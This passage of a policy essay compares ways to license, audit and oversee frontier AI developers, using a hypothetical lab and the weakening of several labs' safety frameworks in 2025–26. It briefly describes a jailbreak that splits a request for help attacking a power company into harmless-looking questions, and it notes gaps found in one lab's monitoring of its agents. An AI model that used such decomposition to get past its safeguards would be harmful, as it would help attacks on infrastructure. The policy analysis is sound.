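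The commentary accepts that companies might choose the most lenient evaluator, and relies on the common minimum to limit the damage. Dividing the work by subject has another weakness, because no existing agency is the obvious one to handle loss of control.

### A licence by default

Beier and MacCarthy would keep licensing with the government but limit how long officials can take to decide on an application. Their model is the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and then usually wait 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more information. Once the wait ends, the companies may complete the deal, and officials who want to stop it must go to court.

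In the AI version, Halden would submit Kestrel's audit and receive its licence unless the licensing body objected in time. This protects Halden from an official who never answers, but it makes the public bear the risk of an understaffed office.

A mistake would also be harder to correct than in merger review, because officials can sue to break up a bad merger years later but cannot recall open weights. The deadline would be safer if it ran only from the date the file was complete, and if an audit with an unresolved serious fault did not count as complete. Beier and MacCarthy discuss neither point.

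### Who pays the auditor

Someone has to pay the auditor who tells Halden that Kestrel is not ready. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade the securities they wanted to sell. Lorica (2026) recalls in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that many shaky mortgage-backed securities ended up with top grades. California's ban on payment by result is unlikely to be enough to prevent similar leniency in AI audits, because an auditor on a flat fee still hopes for next year's contract.

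Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose a more thorough separation. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standard, while AI companies would pay for testing tools that all evaluators share. Organisations with a record of public-interest work, such as the research institute RAND, would carry out the evaluations. The companies would commit money and access to their models for several years at a time, so that they could not quietly withdraw them after a bad report. It is less clear who would supply the outside money.

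Thomas's practical answer is a levy on the companies that sell computing power. They would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer would have much control over the budget. The levy would protect auditors best if Halden also could not choose its auditor.

| Design | Who writes | Who checks | Who can stop a model | Who pays the checker | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
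| FINRA for AI, in Thomas's version | The private body, with the supervisor's approval | The private body's examiners | The private body before release; the supervisor afterwards | Computing providers, through a levy | Leniency towards the industry, as critics allege of FINRA |
| Standards board | An independent board | Outside auditors | Nobody, unless a regulator insists on a clean audit | The developer, if AI follows accounting | Auditors who want to keep a client, as at Enron |
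| California's verifiers | Each verifier, within state criteria | The same verifier | Nobody | The developer, but not by result | Lenient verifiers, as with credit ratings, or no audit at all |
| Regulatory market | Private regulators, to meet public goals | The same regulators | The private regulator, backed by the government | The developer | A race towards the laxest regulator |
| Licence by default | A technical agency such as NIST | Approved auditors | The licensing body, if it acts in time | Not specified | Approval because nobody read the file |

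### When Halden disagrees with its auditor

Suppose Halden has finished Kestrel and wants to release it in three weeks. Its auditor reports a serious fault. A user can split a request for help with attacking a power company into twelve harmless-looking questions, and Kestrel will answer all of them. Halden objects that the auditor tested Kestrel without the finished product's monitoring system, which watches whole conversations. The auditor replies that a thief who stole the weights would run Kestrel without that system too. Both may be right on the facts, because they disagree about what the test should measure.

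Under Thomas's version of FINRA, Kestrel stays off the market because it has not passed. Halden and the body's staff first try to settle, perhaps by rerunning the test with monitoring switched on. If they can't settle, Halden gets a formal hearing and can appeal to the board, then to the public supervisor and then to a federal court. Halden can make its full case, but it loses sales every week the process takes.

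An independent standards board might already have decided how auditors should test the product. Its standard could require them to test it as customers will use it, as Halden argues, or to assume it has been stolen, as the auditor argues. If the standard doesn't cover the question, the auditor can refuse to give Kestrel a clean report, but Halden can still release it unless a regulator requires a clean report first.

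California's verifier law would let Halden go ahead on schedule. But the auditor's finding could come out later in a lawsuit, so Halden's lawyers may be more cautious than its engineers.

In a regulatory market, Halden would be tempted to switch to a regulator that tests with monitoring on. Officials could forbid Halden from switching while a serious finding is unresolved, or require it to show the finding to the next regulator.

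If licences are granted by default, the auditor's finding goes to the licensing body in a file that may run to thousands of pages. If an official reads it and objects, Kestrel is delayed. If nobody reads it before the deadline, Halden receives a licence for a model that its own auditor considers dangerous.

Whichever design Congress chose, it would have to decide whether Halden can release Kestrel while its dispute with the auditor is unresolved. If it can, a ruling for the auditor may come too late. Making Halden wait for the last appeal could let a mistaken auditor keep a safe model off the market for a year. The Cato Institute's commentary suggests fixed deadlines for the agency's review and, in some cases, permission to deploy with interim safeguards during an appeal. For example, Halden might monitor Kestrel's use and sell it only to customers whose identity it has checked, until a public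 official has ruled and given reasons.

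## Speed: how quickly each can set and change a safeguard

Halden and its auditor disagree partly about how long a safe model may have to wait. Speed is also the most common reason for leaving safeguards to the President, since Congress is widely known to be slow. The dates of events in 2025 and 2026 are enough to check how slow each institution is.

| Safeguard | Clock starts | Adopted after | In effect after |
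|---|---|---|---|
| Export directive on Anthropic's models | Release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 3 days | 3 days |
| Executive Order 14409 | Announcement of Mythos, 7 April 2026 | 56 days | 116 days, when its voluntary framework was due |
| August framework | Signing of the order, 2 June 2026 | 60 days, by the White House's account | Unclear; voluntary and unpublished |
| Joint Commitment | Hugging Face's report of the break-in, 16 July 2026 | 75 days | 168 days, the deadline for hiring auditors |
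| Illinois SB 315 | Filing of the AI text, 11 May 2026 | 56 days | 235 days; 600 for audits |
| California SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | About 265 days | About 360 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Introduction, March 2025 | About 290 days | About 670 days |
| Revision of Anthropic's safety framework | Previous version, May 2025 | About nine months | The same |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduction, 23 July 2026 | Not passed after 135 days | – |

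These figures depend heavily on the starting date chosen. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) traces the Illinois bill to January 2025, which would mean it took 528 days to become law. But the bill then made only technical changes to a lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Senator Mary Edly-Allen replaced the whole text with rules for frontier AI on 11 May 2026. Both chambers passed it 18 days later, the House by 110 votes to none, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). (Latham & Watkins (2026) give the signing date as 7 July.) The law took 153 days if counted from an earlier bill of the same name, which Edly-Allen filed in February.

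By the shortest fair count, the Illinois legislature took exactly as long to pass a law as Trump took to respond to Mythos with an order. Illinois had a head start because its drafters borrowed much of the text from California and New York. California's time could be counted as about twenty months, starting from SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, or as under three months, starting from July 2025, when legislators added the main duties to SB 53.

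The 60-day figure for the August framework is also open to doubt, because it rests on what an official told Semafor. Forlini (2026) reported that companies went to Washington three days after the deadline to review "the current draft". Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that those present were still discussing whether they needed another meeting.

The nine-month figure for Anthropic is how often the company revised its policy. It could have done so faster, because it doesn't need anyone's permission to publish a new version.

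### How fast the models change

In May 2026 Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months, or about one every 15 days. Nobody seems to have published a newer count, but Anthropic and OpenAI alone announced Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the GPT-5.6 series between 9 and 26 June. At Chilson's rate, developers would release nearly four models in the 56 days that Trump and Illinois each needed, and about forty before the first Illinois audit duties begin.

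At the same rate, officials would have two models under review at any time if each waited 30 days. The draft order that leaked in May allowed up to 90 days, which would have meant up to six at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, doubted that the Commerce Department's testing centre had the resources for that.

Many releases are small updates that need no new rule, so a measure of ability is a better comparison. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling in a little over four months since 2023. On that trend, the length grows by about a third in 56 days and roughly fourfold in the time a bill like SB 53 takes to go from introduction to signature. It would grow more than twentyfold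 between the day Edly-Allen filed her text and the day Illinois starts requiring audits.

The trend covers software work and does not directly measure danger. But it strengthens the case for leaving detailed tests out of a statute.

### The first response

A developer can respond before anyone else because it sees the model first. Anthropic restricted Mythos from the day it announced the model, so the public was never exposed to an unrestricted version. That speed depends on the company noticing the danger and wanting to act. OpenAI failed to notice the danger in the Hugging Face case.

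After the developer, the President is clearly the fastest. No legislature could have matched Lutnick's three days by passing a new law.

A President can also abandon a safeguard at short notice. Trump was due to sign the order on frontier models on 21 May, 44 days after the Mythos announcement. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that David Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, reportedly to pass on the industry's worry that voluntary review would turn into licensing. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed the order twelve days later, with the maximum review period cut from 90 days to 30.

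Twelve days is a short delay compared with the others in the table. It is more worrying that the date and the length of the review both seem to have depended on who reached the President.

### A rule that lasts

State legislatures do best at passing binding rules that the next official cannot simply cancel. Three states have passed such rules, but Congress has not. Gao reported Amodei's warning that AI could go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses in the years Congress needs to legislate.

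The President can write a general rule quickly, but it may not last. Biden's order lasted 448 days. SB 53 is not quite that old, so the claim that statutes last longer still rests on how hard they are to repeal rather than on any record in frontier AI.

A presidential rule can also change while its text stays the same. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order's voluntary programme de facto licensing 24 days after Trump signed it. If that is right, the rule changed in less than a month, with no published date for developers to look up. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies wanted to know early whether the models they were still developing would be covered. For a company planning a training run, a rule that officials can change in a week may be less useful than one that took a year to write.

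The companies gave no dates when they agreed on the Joint Commitment in September, but the White House published some on 3 December. Each of the six companies is to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

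Even so, if the companies keep to this schedule, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later. The legislators chose that delay and could have made it shorter.

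### Correcting a mistake

If the June directive was a mistake, as Anthropic maintains, its correction was quick for a government decision, and probably quicker than a lawsuit would have been. The government allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again after 14 days and lifted the controls on both models after 18. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates Fable's return to 1 July, the nineteenth day.

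It is less clear whether the mistake corrected in those 18 days was the officials' or Anthropic's. Anthropic said that all eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable. That supports the company's view that officials overreacted. But Anthropic also used the time to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless coding requests than before, a problem that may take longer to fix.

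The administration was much slower to give way over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. A court blocked one version of the designation within weeks and set it aside after 181 days, but the other version was still in force in late November. The executive branch can therefore correct itself in under three weeks when officials want to, but otherwise the company has to wait for the courts.

A developer can correct its own rule fastest, if somebody inside the company sees the error and the executives agree it is one. A legislature is the slowest. If Illinois had set its threshold at the wrong level, correcting it would take another bill, and perhaps another year if the session had ended.

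The ranking therefore depends on the task. Developers and the President are the fastest to respond at first, but state legislatures have done better at making rules that bind whoever holds office next. Legislatures are the slowest to correct mistakes, and how the President ranks on this depends on whether he admits the mistake.

### Fast powers in a slow law

Advocates of legislation can fairly reply that the table measures how long a law takes to pass, not how fast officials can act under it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI asked for "well-defined government response capabilities, in place before the next major incident". Congress would go through the slow process of passing the law once, and officials could then use the power as often as they needed.

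Had the FRONTIER Act been in force on 12 June, Lutnick could have stopped Fable that evening, provided that he found an imminent catastrophic risk and explained in writing why he could not let Anthropic respond first. The paperwork would have delayed him by an hour or a day. If Anthropic had used its full ten days to ask for a hearing and Lutnick his full 30 to rule, the decision would have come on 22 July, three weeks after Fable returned. The government could therefore act about as quickly under the bill as the President can without it, but correcting an error could take longer.

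ARI's blueprint would have been faster both to set a safeguard and to change it. The 72 hours would have run out at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June unless the government had asked a court for more time and had the evidence to justify it. Anthropic says officials had offered only verbal evidence on the Friday. They would have had one weekend to turn it into something a judge could assess, a deadline that would be hard to meet if the danger were real and new.

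Congress can also let an agency set the rules, so that officials can adjust a test without a new act. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on administrative law to ask when people should hand decisions to AI systems, and it describes how the law constrains delegation to agencies. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Judges who cannot tell whether a technical decision was correct can still check that the agency gave its true reasons and considered the evidence.

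Those checks take time, and delegated rules are often slower than their advocates suggest. The Commerce Department began collecting reports under Biden's order within about three months, but it did not propose a permanent regulation until September 2024 and had not finished it when Trump revoked the order. At Chilson's rate, developers would release twelve models before the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for minimum requirements.

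Beier and MacCarthy propose deemed approval, which grants a licence by default. This would limit how long Halden waits for a licence, but it would not speed up a response to danger.

### Rules made in a panic

Trump's allies have sometimes treated having no rule as the fastest arrangement, since developers can then launch without waiting. Frazier and Rozenshtein disagreed in May, after the cancelled signing. They predicted that when a serious AI cyberattack came, the White House would have no orderly process and would improvise under immense political pressure. They wrote that the real choice was between regulation that people could contest now and regulation that was "indiscriminate and panicked later".

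Seventeen days after they published this, Lutnick sent his letter. The letter's untested legal basis and worldwide reach matched much of their warning. But Trump had already signed the order they wanted, and its voluntary process, whose details were still unwritten, was not enough to prevent an improvised response.

Congress can also act hastily in a crisis. It passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That was faster than Trump's order or the Illinois law, and few people cite the act as an example of careful drafting. Several of its powers had expiry dates, but Congress later renewed most of them. An emergency power over AI models that lapses after 90 days could likewise become permanent through repeated renewals.

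The best evidence on speed would come from timing the first use of a statutory emergency power, in days from the discovery of a danger to the order, from the order to published reasons, and from a successful objection to the model's return. The President would have little advantage left on speed if officials could stop a model within three days and undo a wrong order in fewer than 18, but his supporters would have been right if officials spent weeks drafting findings while a dangerous model stayed on sale. Congress could get a first estimate before any disaster by asking the Commerce Department to run the FRONTIER Act's procedure as an exercise on the facts of June 2026, with Anthropic's engineers arguing the other side, and to time each step.

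## Whether voluntary safeguards last under competition

A developer can adopt a safeguard faster than any government can, but it can drop one just as fast. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI and judged that the laboratories' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design, although they are the ones that apply to the most capable systems. Competition can make such commitments harder to keep by putting the developers that honor them at a disadvantage.

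### Why a company breaks a promise it wants everyone to keep

Suppose Halden and a competitor, Marlow, have each promised to test their next model for three months before release. The invented figures below show each company's profit in millions of dollars.

| | Marlow waits | Marlow releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Halden waits** | Halden 50, Marlow 50 | Halden 10, Marlow 70 |
| **Halden releases now** | Halden 70, Marlow 10 | Halden 30, Marlow 30 |

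Both companies would do better if they both waited than if they both rushed, because a rush leads to accidents, lawsuits and price cuts. But Halden earns 20 more by releasing now, whatever Marlow does. It gets 70 instead of 50 if Marlow waits, and 30 instead of 10 if Marlow releases. Marlow faces the same payoffs, so both release, and each earns 30 instead of the 50 it would have earned if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both companies sincerely want the tests.

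A penalty can change the result. If Halden is certain to be fined 25 for an early release, it gets 45 by rushing while Marlow waits and 5 if both rush, so waiting is better in both cases. But if officials catch only one breach in four, the fine has to be more than 80 to have the same effect. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own safety framework, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what counts as a violation. One such fine would not change Halden's choice, and Halden might avoid it by rewriting the framework first.

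Even if Halden verifies that Marlow is waiting, it still earns more by releasing. Verification helps when the companies face the same choice with model after model, and each waits only as long as the other has kept its word. By cheating, Halden gains 20 once and loses 20 on every later model. It therefore does at least as well by keeping its promise if there is at least an even chance of another such round after each model. If Marlow would discover the breach one model late, that chance must be at least about 71 per cent. Inspectors are therefore useful even if they cannot punish anyone, because they shorten the time in which a company can profit from cheating.

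A company has less reason to keep voluntary safeguards if it expects its next model to decide the race, because it would have no future cooperation to lose by dropping them. Several developers are trying to automate AI research, which could lead a company to expect this.

If customers avoided untested models, knowing that a rival was waiting could be enough to make a company wait, even if the two faced the choice only once. Suppose banks refused to buy an untested model, so that a company releasing early on its own earned 45 instead of 70. Halden would then wait whenever it was sure that Marlow was waiting too. The best evidence on voluntary safeguards therefore comes from cases where a company lost sales or its place at the frontier by keeping a promise.

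### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and used them to score all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed about three-quarters of the time and settled their disagreements with their colleagues. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024.

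The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and Apple, which signed about a year after most of the others, came last with 13.

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Only Anthropic published evidence of a programme to detect insiders who might steal model weights, and eleven companies scored zero on every part of the promise to protect weights. We would expect this pattern from the payoff table, because security is expensive and customers rarely see it. But there may be innocent explanations, since a company may have good reasons to keep its security secret, and some signers build few models of their own.

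The scores can also overstate what companies have done. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not show how much the companies would have done without any promise.

In Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Eight of the 20 signers had not published the safety framework they had promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Stelling and colleagues name six of them, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

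Some signers had not published a framework. This is the clearest failure in the record, because publishing a document takes little work and anybody can check whether a company has done it. None of the three Chinese signers had published one, which also weakens the argument that voluntary rules can cover foreign companies beyond the reach of Congress.

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks that did appear against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

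| Company | Public evidence of keeping the White House promises | Strength of the written framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (DeepMind for the framework) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| Inflection | 37% | None published |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% |

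The two columns measure different things, so a lower figure in the second does not mean that a company got worse. The framework study scored only the text of each framework, against a deliberately demanding benchmark. Its scores do not show how careful a company is in practice or whether it follows its framework. Anthropic's score is for the version it replaced in February 2026.

Whether a promise lasts depends heavily on how precisely it is worded. Most frameworks say the company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate". Halden could never break a promise to consider pausing.

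Public documents also contain little about what happens inside a company. In 2026, outside testers found gaps that neither scoring study could have detected in one developer's monitoring of its own AI agents. The developer then extended the monitoring.

### Promises that became weaker

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both loosened some of the wording without a clear explanation.

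In February 2025, xAI's draft safety policy promised outside tests of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in some cases. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The August version of the policy dropped those thresholds and the promise of outside tests, and said only that xAI "may notify" law enforcement. The timing raises the suspicion that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but doesn't prove it.

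Google DeepMind's safety policy had defined one danger level partly as AI that doubles the 2020 to 2024 pace of AI progress. The next version replaced that figure with "substantially accelerating". It also allowed the company to consider how much risk its models add to the risk from competitors' models.

Clauses about competitors are now common, and they can interact. If Halden may relax its safeguards when Marlow does, and Marlow may do the same when Halden does, a lapse by either company can weaken safeguards at both. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, has correctly replied that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage, which is the difficulty shown in the payoff table.

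### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most important change came from Anthropic, which had published the first framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model in training reached a level that required stronger security than Anthropic had, the company wrote, "we will pause training" until that security was in place.

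A footnote allowed an exception to the promise. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", but it would say so openly and press the government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, traces how this exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, but the second version of the policy broadened it.

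On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations it says, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic kept the protections it already had. It also still promises to delay a highly capable model, meaning roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations:

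- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed to show that it has contained the catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

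In the example, Halden used to promise to wait, with an exception in a footnote. Now it promises to wait if Marlow is far behind or has proved that it is being careful. That is a reasonable strategy for a repeated game. But several developers are close together and their safeguards are uneven, so neither condition is met. The second condition also requires evidence about every competitor, which nobody yet collects.

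Anthropic's main argument is that one careful company cannot make the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, because models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge but this did not establish that they were dangerous. The federal government had moved slowly. Some of the stronger protections might also be impossible for one company to build, and RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

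Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise, and that some concluded safety commitments from any laboratory were worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that competitors' behaviour might lead it to do so. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the commitment was binding.

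Both descriptions are partly right. The footnote was public, but it was the seventeenth, and Anthropic benefits if readers see the policy called a commitment in the first line and don't read that far. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul text, whose promise not to develop or deploy a model has no exception for competitors. The new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, but a formal breach would be difficult to prove because each signer sets its own thresholds.

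Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules, and that Anthropic would be evaluating itself. Anthropic must get outside review of its new risk reports only when the model is highly capable and the company has removed important information from the public version. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board, the power to ask for a review in other cases.

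Even so, Williams and Freund were fairly positive overall. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also pointed out that the old design gave the company a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one triggered expensive measures or a pause. Their complaint that Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation is somewhat weaker now than in March, because Amodei has since asked for binding federal rules.

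The company repeated its wording on unilateral commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

Competition weakens some voluntary rules faster than others. On the day version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect, Pete Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum over its two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic lost a customer by keeping those limits, but it could have lost its place at the frontier by pausing development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

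### Chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Its manufacturers' association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that members had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no outside inspection and no real penalty for ignoring the codes.

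Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested the results using federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. It found that members improved more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme, and that firms that polluted more than others in their line of business had been more likely to join. Membership may have helped protect their reputations without making them change. The association later required outside certification.

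The nuclear industry did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It grades each plant after an inspection by a team that includes staff from other operators. The operators' chief executives hear one another's grades in private. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credited this peer pressure with much of the improvement in safety after the accident.

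But INPO was also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close plants. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect until 1987, when the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and senior executives left.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, and most of the differences make voluntary safeguards less likely to last among AI developers. Nuclear operators in those years were largely local monopolies, so a utility could spend a year on repairs without losing customers to the one in the next state. Their gain from cheating in the payoff table would have been close to zero. Halden, by contrast, could lose a large customer in a week. Like the operators, AI developers fear that a disaster at one company would bring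 strict regulation for all of them. The Joint Commitment gives them something like INPO's regular meetings, but they have no common inspectors, shared grades or regulator that can shut them down.

### Learning or retreat

The companies' best reply is that a safety rule should change when the evidence does, because keeping a bad rule for the sake of consistency would protect nobody. Anthropic found that its thresholds were unclear, said so, and published its reasons along with the new text. The companies also argue that restraint by one company helps its least careful competitor. That argument is stronger against a long pause in development than against a short delay before release, and it assumes that a company does more good by keeping its lead than by setting an example. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its promise before the promise had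 been tested.

A company can still show restraint after its promise to do so has ended, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos less than two months later. But Marlow cannot plan around a decision that it hears about only on the day. If Halden wants its restraint to make Marlow more careful, it has to commit in advance in a way that Marlow can check.

Timing is one clue to whether a company is revising a rule because it has learned something or because it wants to weaken a commitment. A revision is less suspicious if it comes long before the rule applies to any model than if it comes as a model approaches the threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it published version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its next threshold for automated AI research, but said that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. In May 2025, it both excluded sophisticated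 insiders from its security standard and applied the standard to a model for the first time. Neither case proves bad faith, since companies also learn most about a rule when they are about to use it.

The direction of the changes also matters, because companies that revised their safeguards only as they learned more would sometimes find a rule too weak and strengthen it. Anthropic's changes have gone both ways. It gave up its commitment to pause, but it added regular risk reports that also cover some models it uses only internally. Published reasons help outsiders judge such changes, although they are only the company's own account. SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish a justification for any material change to its framework within 30 days.

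*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test of whether anyone is really in control. A company should name the person responsible for the decision, give a date, publish a number that others can measure, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop. By that standard, a framework that has never delayed a model is very little evidence of control, unless the company has rehearsed a delay in front of outsiders.

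The most direct evidence would come from applying the old rules to the new models. An independent reviewer with access to Anthropic's test results could examine every model since February 2026 and report whether version 2.2 would have delayed it. If the old policy would have delayed none of them, the change has made no difference so far. If it would have delayed any, Anthropic would need to show that the old threshold measured the wrong thing or that other protections had made the delay unnecessary. A reviewer could test xAI's deleted thresholds and Google DeepMind's deleted figure in the same way.

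## Accountability: who can question, correct or remove the decision-maker

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An independent reviewer might find that xAI's deleted thresholds would have held back a later model, but this would not be accountability under Bovens's definition, because the reviewer could not make xAI explain the deletion or reverse it.

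By this definition, Halden is accountable for Kestrel's test results only if somebody can ask why it left out a test and impose a consequence for a bad answer, such as a fine, a veto or the loss of a job. The consequence only has to be possible. Publishing the results on Halden's website is not enough. Consulting people before a decision is not enough either, because it does not require anyone to justify the decision afterwards.

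Rost applied Bovens's conditions to the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices and rated the agency's accountability strong. The agency publishes summaries of its decisions, advisory committees debate the evidence, and officials can recall a device. The rating is one analyst's judgement, but it gives a standard for comparing four decisions about frontier AI. The statute in the table is the FRONTIER Act as drafted.

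| Decision | What outsiders can learn | Who can question and judge it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export directive, June 2026 | Reporters saw the letter; officials did not publish the test results | House members, who got some answers in July; courts, on narrow grounds | A court could strike it down, Congress could amend the export law, or the President could dismiss the Commerce Secretary |
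| August framework | Participating companies know the details; the public does not | Congress, if it obtains the text | Congress could replace it; the order gives companies no right to enforce its terms |
| Statute with court review | The law, and each final order with reasons, redacted where necessary | The department at a hearing, then a federal court; Congress receives a copy | The court can set the order aside, and voters can remove the legislators |
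| Company's change to its own framework | The new text and, under California law, a published justification | The company's board; staff, customers and journalists can ask but cannot compel an answer | The board can reverse the change, or the company may lose staff and customers |

The directive does better on accountability than the framework, although it harmed Anthropic much more. A House committee could make the official in charge of export controls defend the directive in public. His answers were thin and nobody has faced consequences, but the committee's members know enough to keep asking questions.

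Outsiders cannot judge a framework they have not read, and letting three developers comment on a draft was only consultation. The open questions Conner listed include who has access to the framework and whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested American models before their release.

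Companies can be more open than the government and still answer to nobody outside. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, anyone could read the old text, the new text and the reasons, but no outsider had the power to reject the change. California now requires some of this openness from the largest developers, which must also report serious incidents within 15 days, as Gadinis noted. The federal statute does best in the table, but it is the only one of the four that does not yet exist.

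### Why Congress cannot promise an independent regulator

People who distrust both the White House and the companies often want an independent agency whose commissioners a President cannot fire over policy disagreements. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) makes such an agency very hard to create.

In March 2025, Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). By law he could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these, and said that keeping the two would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the restriction was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to limit the President's power to remove FTC commissioners.

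Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that because the Constitution gives executive power to a single President, officials who use that power must answer to him, and so he must be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. Roberts presented the President's power to dismiss officials as a protection for voters, because people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire" when officials use power badly.

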